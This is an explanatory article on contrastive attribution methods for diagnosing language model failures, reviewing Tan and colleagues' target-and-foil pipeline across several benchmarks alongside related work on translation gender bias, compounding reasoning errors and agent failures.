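1. Find the first wrong token in the output, which becomes the target. Four language models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, each propose a token, and a person checks the most popular choice.
2. Find a foil. Among the model's ten most likely tokens at that position, take the highest-ranked one that would restore a correct answer. If there is none, search the top ten of a larger model from the same family, and if that fails too, choose a foil by hand.
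3. Keep the pair only if the target's logit exceeds the foil's by more than 1, which makes the wrong token at least 2.7 times as likely as the right one.
4. Compute an AttnLRP map of the difference between the two logits.
5. If the map doesn't explain the error, trace the difference through the model's layers.

Most failures never reached the fourth step.

| Benchmark | Task | Failures | Usable pairs | Lost: no valid foil | Lost: no clear first wrong token |
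|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% | 67.3% | 0% |
| GAIA2 | Agent tasks | 300 | 17.0% | 68% | 5% |
| MATH | Mathematics | 91 | 40.7% | 37.7% | 6.7% |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | 270 | 19.6% | 36.8% | 43.3% |

Overall, about 21% of failures gave a usable pair. Usually, no single replacement token led back to a correct answer, but for code it was even harder to decide where the error began. The remaining failures were excluded because the output never ended or the logit gap was too small. The published figures for IFEval don't fully agree, since the listed losses would leave 13.5% of failures, not the reported 20.8%.

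The four language models often disagreed about which token was the first wrong one. At least two of them chose the same token in only 56% to 74% of cases, depending on the benchmark. This rose to 87% to 89% when Tan and colleagues counted choices within three tokens of each other as agreement, but a difference of that size can still matter because each token has its own attribution map.

The results seem less sensitive to the choice of foil. Other plausible foils left most of the top ten tokens unchanged, so Tan and colleagues suggest that the rule for choosing foils could be looser. The strict rule guarantees that the choice between the two tokens matters, but it also selects failures that changing one token can repair, which are probably the easiest to explain with a single attribution map.

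### The forbidden comma

One IFEval prompt asked for a travel itinerary for Japan in a Shakespearean style, without any commas. Qwen3-0.6B began with "In the land of thy golden halls" and then wrote a comma. The target is the comma and the foil is "and", so a token with a negative score favours "and". The word "commas" in the instruction should therefore have a strongly negative score, which it did for the larger Qwen3-4B but not for Qwen3-0.6B.

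Tan and colleagues call this pattern underweighting a relevant token, and it was the most common one on all four benchmarks. Among 20 IFEval failures of Qwen3-0.6B, 70% showed only underweighting, 5% showed only overweighting of an irrelevant token, and 25% showed both.

In one example of overweighting, the task was to write a function that lists the even digits between two numbers a and b, given in either order. After "for num in range", Qwen3-0.6B wrote "(a" where "(min" would have been right. The map gave a high score to the "(a" in the function's first line, as if the model had copied it. Qwen3-8B gave that token much less weight.

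The map measures how much "commas" contributed, but calling it "underweighted" is partly a judgement that it should have contributed more. That judgement may be wrong here. When Tan and colleagues compared methods on the same prompt, AttnLRP gave high importance to "not allowed" and "commas", while plain gradients gave higher scores to "Japan" and "Shakespearean". If that comparison also used Qwen3-0.6B, "commas" had a large positive score, so the instruction may have pushed the model towards a comma. A developer might fix this by rewording the instruction to avoid the word "comma", whereas an instruction that the model had ignored would need more emphasis.

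### When the input map is silent

Outside the agent tasks, Tan and colleagues analysed 57 usable failures in detail and found a clear explanation in the input map for 34 of them (60%). The map explained most failures in instruction following, agent tasks and code, but failures in mathematics were much harder to explain this way.

In one mathematics problem, Qwen3-0.6B wrote that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about 1.4, then added a "0" where the next digit should have been "1". The attribution map could highlight the numbers in the expression, but the error was in how the model calculated with them.

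For such cases, Tan and colleagues built a graph whose nodes are the model's internal vectors, one for each token at each layer. The weight of an edge is how much of a later vector's relevance came from an earlier vector. They computed these weights using gradient times input with AttnLRP's altered rules. This would normally take one backward pass per token, so they processed many copies of the text together. For a text of 252 tokens, running 16 copies at once cut the time from 1.26 to 0.09 seconds. They then removed the weakest edges, keeping 85% of the relevance between each pair of layers.

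The main example is a prompt instructing the model to repeat a request word for word before answering it. Qwen3-0.6B repeated the request and should then have opened its answer with "<<", because the request called for names in double angle brackets. It wrote "First" instead, which had a logit 5.25 higher and was therefore about 190 times as likely. In the graph, the two tokens gained relevance at similar rates until layer 16, where "<<" rose from 6.7 to 14.0 and passed "First". Large gains in layers 18, 20 and 23 then put "First" above "<<" again, where it finished.

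The graph shows where in the model the wrong token gained the higher score, but not why. A simpler explanation is that "First" follows the request in the prompt, and the model probably just kept copying. The input map had already shown "First" in the prompt as strong evidence for the error, so a developer might well have stopped there without using the graph.

In another mathematics failure, the graph attributed most of the preference for the wrong token to the beginning-of-text marker and very little to the reasoning. Such markers often get large scores, so Tan and colleagues grey them out in their input maps. A reader of the map would therefore have missed the main contributor.

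Tan and colleagues also tried to sort the 23 unclear failures into types automatically, but found no consistent groups. Two patterns did hold across the cases. The more robust was that the sources of relevance varied by layer. In the early layers, most of the relevance at the last token did not come from other tokens. The contribution of other words peaked in the middle layers, and the influence of the marker at the beginning of the text grew in the late ones. The second pattern was that the largest shifts in relevance tended to occur in the last six to eight of the model's 28 layers, which is where they recommend intervening.

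### How reliable are the diagnoses?

Two people sorted the failures by hand, first by whether the map or graph explained the error and then by pattern. Before they discussed their criteria, they agreed on whether it explained the error in 71% of cases for IFEval, 50% for mathematics and 47% for code. They agreed on the pattern in 39%, 40% and 58% of cases, respectively. The 39% for IFEval is lower than the agreement of about 56% expected if both had assigned patterns at random in the final proportions of 70%, 5% and 25%.

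After the discussion, agreement on code rose to 88% for the first question and 83% for the pattern. Tan and colleagues give no such figures for the other benchmarks. The finding that underweighting dominates therefore depends on categories that two experts initially applied quite differently.

A masking test provides evidence that doesn't depend on these labels. For 60 failures, Tan and colleagues masked the highest-scoring tokens one after another until the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice.

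| Method | Average tokens masked | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
| CP-LRP (an older version of LRP) | 2.0 | 100% |
| Plain gradients | 3.7 | 96.7% |

The LRP maps find tokens that the error depends on, and find them faster than gradients do. But the test counts any change in the model's first choice as a success, even a change to another wrong token, and it has no random order for comparison. Masked text is also unlike ordinary text, which is a common problem with such tests.

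The test provides little evidence about underweighting in particular. It masks tokens that pushed the model towards the error, but the usual diagnosis was that another token pushed too weakly against it. One could test that diagnosis by repeating the instruction about commas and checking whether this prevents the comma more often than repeating an unrelated sentence does.

Tan and colleagues compared three attribution methods, but did not compare contrastive maps with ordinary maps of the wrong token. An ordinary map of the comma might also have shown that the word "commas" did nothing to prevent the comma. The study shows that contrastive maps can be used on real failures, but not that naming the right token improved the diagnosis.

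The paper's abstract reports useful signals in "some failure cases", while the project page reports meaningful patterns "in the majority of cases". That majority refers only to usable failures. If input maps explain 60% of the 21% of failures that are usable, they explain about one in eight of all failures.

### Do larger models improve for the right reasons?

Tan and colleagues also tested Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on Qwen3-0.6B's IFEval failures. The larger models usually ranked the right token higher, and their attribution maps had more negative scores, including for the instruction. Tan and colleagues take this as evidence that the larger models take more account of the prompt's instructions.

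Much of this shift follows from the method. LRP divides up the difference between the two logits, so when a model comes to prefer the foil, some scores must be negative. The total mostly reflects that the model now gets the answer right. The instruction's share is more informative, but the scores for the task description and the answer so far also became more negative.

They found a similar trend in Olmo-3-7B-Think. They collected failures from step 1,000 of its fine-tuning and followed them through 12 later checkpoints. The largest change came between steps 1,000 and 2,000. We should expect some improvement there even without any learning, because they picked examples that the first checkpoint happened to fail. Following a second set of failures, chosen at a later checkpoint, through both earlier and later checkpoints would show how much of the change was due to selection.

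The models had at most 8 billion parameters. Tan and colleagues switched off Qwen3's mode for reasoning at length before answering, except in the agent tasks. With that mode on, 16 of 21 IFEval cases got the same labels as before. In four, the model's different reasoning changed the target or the foil, and in one the output never ended.

### Gender in translation and speech

Translation systems often have to choose between a masculine and a feminine form, so the form not chosen can serve as the foil. Yin and Neubig included some translation examples in 2022. In one, a system translated "it" into French as "il", and the ordinary and contrastive maps both highlighted the English word "vase". The contrastive map, with the feminine "elle" as the foil, also highlighted "nouveau vase", a masculine French phrase the system had already written.

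Hackenbuchner, Tezcan and Daems (2025), in *What Triggers my Model?*, used the method to look for sources of gender bias. They had a system translate 60 English sentences about people of unspecified gender into German, then wrote a version of each translation with the opposite gender by hand. They computed a map for the first token that differed, such as "der" rather than "die".

For the word "consumer" in a sentence about a maker of scotch, the highest-scoring words were "scotch" and "maker", with only 7.9% and 7.5% of the total score. It is hard to tell whether shares that small mean anything, and Hackenbuchner and colleagues point out that no accepted threshold exists. They tried several thresholds and found that the words selected overlapped noticeably with those that people had marked as affecting their own impression of gender. This overlap is evidence that the attributions are plausible,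 but showing that "scotch" influenced the translation would require replacing the word and translating the sentence again.

Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *The Unheard Alternative*, come closer to the comparison that Tan and colleagues left out, although their input is recorded speech rather than text. They explained why a system translated words such as "curious" with a masculine or feminine ending, and tried two ways of including the foil. One subtracts the change in the foil's probability from the change in the target's. The other uses Jacovi and colleagues' ratio, the target's share of the two words' combined probability, and measures how much it falls when part of the sound is missing. For English to French, maps from the subtraction correlated at 0.93 with ordinary maps, and maps from the ratio at 0.33. When the target is far more likely than the foil, subtracting the change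 in the foil's tiny probability has almost no effect. Tan and colleagues avoid this problem by subtracting logits.

Conti and colleagues then deleted the highest-scoring parts of the sound. When they scored by subtraction, deleting 2% stopped the system from producing either form of the word in over 80% of cases. When they scored by ratio, the system still produced one of the two forms in more than 30% of cases after they deleted 20%. Where the system still produced one of the forms, deleting the top 5% changed more than 70% of feminine words to masculine, but the reverse change levelled off at about 30%. They suspect that the system uses the masculine by default, not in response to any particular sound.

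Since the subtraction maps were nearly the same as ordinary ones, this result is good evidence that a foil can isolate what determines a specific choice. The evidence comes from one kind of choice in speech translation, and the test measures exactly what the contrastive map is meant to explain.

Developers can also apply the contrast to parts of the model instead of the input. *Failure by Interference* (2025) studies why language models get closing brackets wrong. It looks for attention heads and neurons that raise the logit of the correct bracket above those of the wrong ones, and separates reliable components from faulty ones that can outweigh them.

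### Errors that build up over many steps

Small error rates compound over long tasks, as *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) describes. If each step has an independent 2% chance of error, a model gets through 50 steps without a mistake only 36% of the time. Contrastive attribution can still work on such failures, because a failed solution may contain just one wrong step, but it fails when the error has no single location.

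For example, a model might calculate 1.0175 to the power of 20 by repeated multiplication, rounding every result to two decimal places.

| Power | Calculation | Model's result | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0175 × 1.0175 | 1.04 | 1.035 |
| 4 | 1.04 × 1.04 | 1.08 | 1.072 |
| 8 | 1.08 × 1.08 | 1.17 | 1.149 |
| 16 | 1.17 × 1.17 | 1.37 | 1.320 |
| 20 | 1.37 × 1.08 | 1.48 | 1.415 |

Each line follows correctly from the lines before it, but the answer should be 1.41. Correcting the result for power 4 to 1.07 gives a final answer of 1.39, and correcting either of the next two results instead gives 1.43. The only single change that gives the right answer is replacing "8" with "1" in the last line, which makes "8" the target and "1" the foil. A map for that pair would highlight 1.37 and 1.08, from which 1.48 follows correctly. The map would accurately explain the last token but wouldn't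 help find the fault, which is rounding at every step.

The same problem arises with steps instead of tokens. *AgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark for finding where agents go wrong, defines the faulty step as the earliest one whose correction is enough to make the final result correct. In the rounding example, the faulty step would again be the last line.

Even an error with a single origin may become visible only later. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* that a wrong step can fit everything before it. If a solution begins "let x be the number of boys" and later treats x as the number of girls, either line could be the mistake, but the first looks harmless until one reads the second. Wang and colleagues therefore check whether each step follows from the previous ones and whether it supports the next. They prove that checking steps only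 against earlier ones cannot always find the earliest detectable inconsistency. Tan and colleagues' four language models are given the whole output, which should help, but if they select a consequence of the error, the attribution map explains that consequence instead of the original error.

Agents make the problem worse because they act on what they did earlier. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) recorded 2,071 actions by Qwen2.5-7B on live websites. In about a third, the model tried to use something that wasn't on its list of available actions, such as a search box that didn't exist. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal vectors could partly predict these errors before the model wrote any of the action (AUC 0.80, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The first wrong token may therefore only reflect a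 decision the model had already made.

The part of the input responsible for the model's choice also varied. Scrambling the list of actions changed a valid choice when the model had no other source for it. But in half of the valid steps, the model had used the same element before and could recover it from its own history. Aghzal and colleagues also tried strengthening attention heads and weakening other components in the late layers, similar to where Tan and colleagues recommend intervening. The best combination corrected only 8.9% of the errors. Steering the model's internal vectors along the direction that the classifier had found corrected 85%, which shows that errors can be corrected without being fully explained. However, steering also spoiled 7% of valid actions and lost much of its effect after a small change in the prompt's format.

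An error in a long conversation can be traced back turn by turn. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes an example in which an airline's agent tells a customer that the travel insurance will give a full refund. A single attribution map puts the most weight on the previous turn, which confirms the cancellation but contains nothing about insurance. The paper's method attributes the statement to earlier turns, then attributes those turns in the same way until it reaches something the user wrote. This traces the statement to the customer's health reasons and to the user ID that the agent had used to look up the booking.

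Across four models, this raised the share of original sources found from 11–38% to 82–94%. Language models produced the reference answers, and people checked samples and settled disputes. Many of the conversations came from GPT-4.1, while a different model supplied the attributions. For those conversations, the results show where the information could have come from, but not what GPT-4.1 relied on.

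Another way is to explain a whole answer at once. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, divide the change in a complete response's log-probability among the words of the context, with positive scores for words that support the response and negative scores for words that oppose it. They use no foil, but one could subtract the log-probability of a correct response:

f = log p(wrong response) − log p(right response)

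Contrasting two complete responses would cover errors spread over many tokens. But the responses usually differ in length and phrasing as well as in the error, and the attribution map would mix the reasons for all these differences. Tan and colleagues propose contrasts between phrases or reasoning steps as future work, which would keep the two texts more similar. Combining such contrasts with turn-by-turn tracing would require a foil for every step, and most intermediate steps have no single right alternative.
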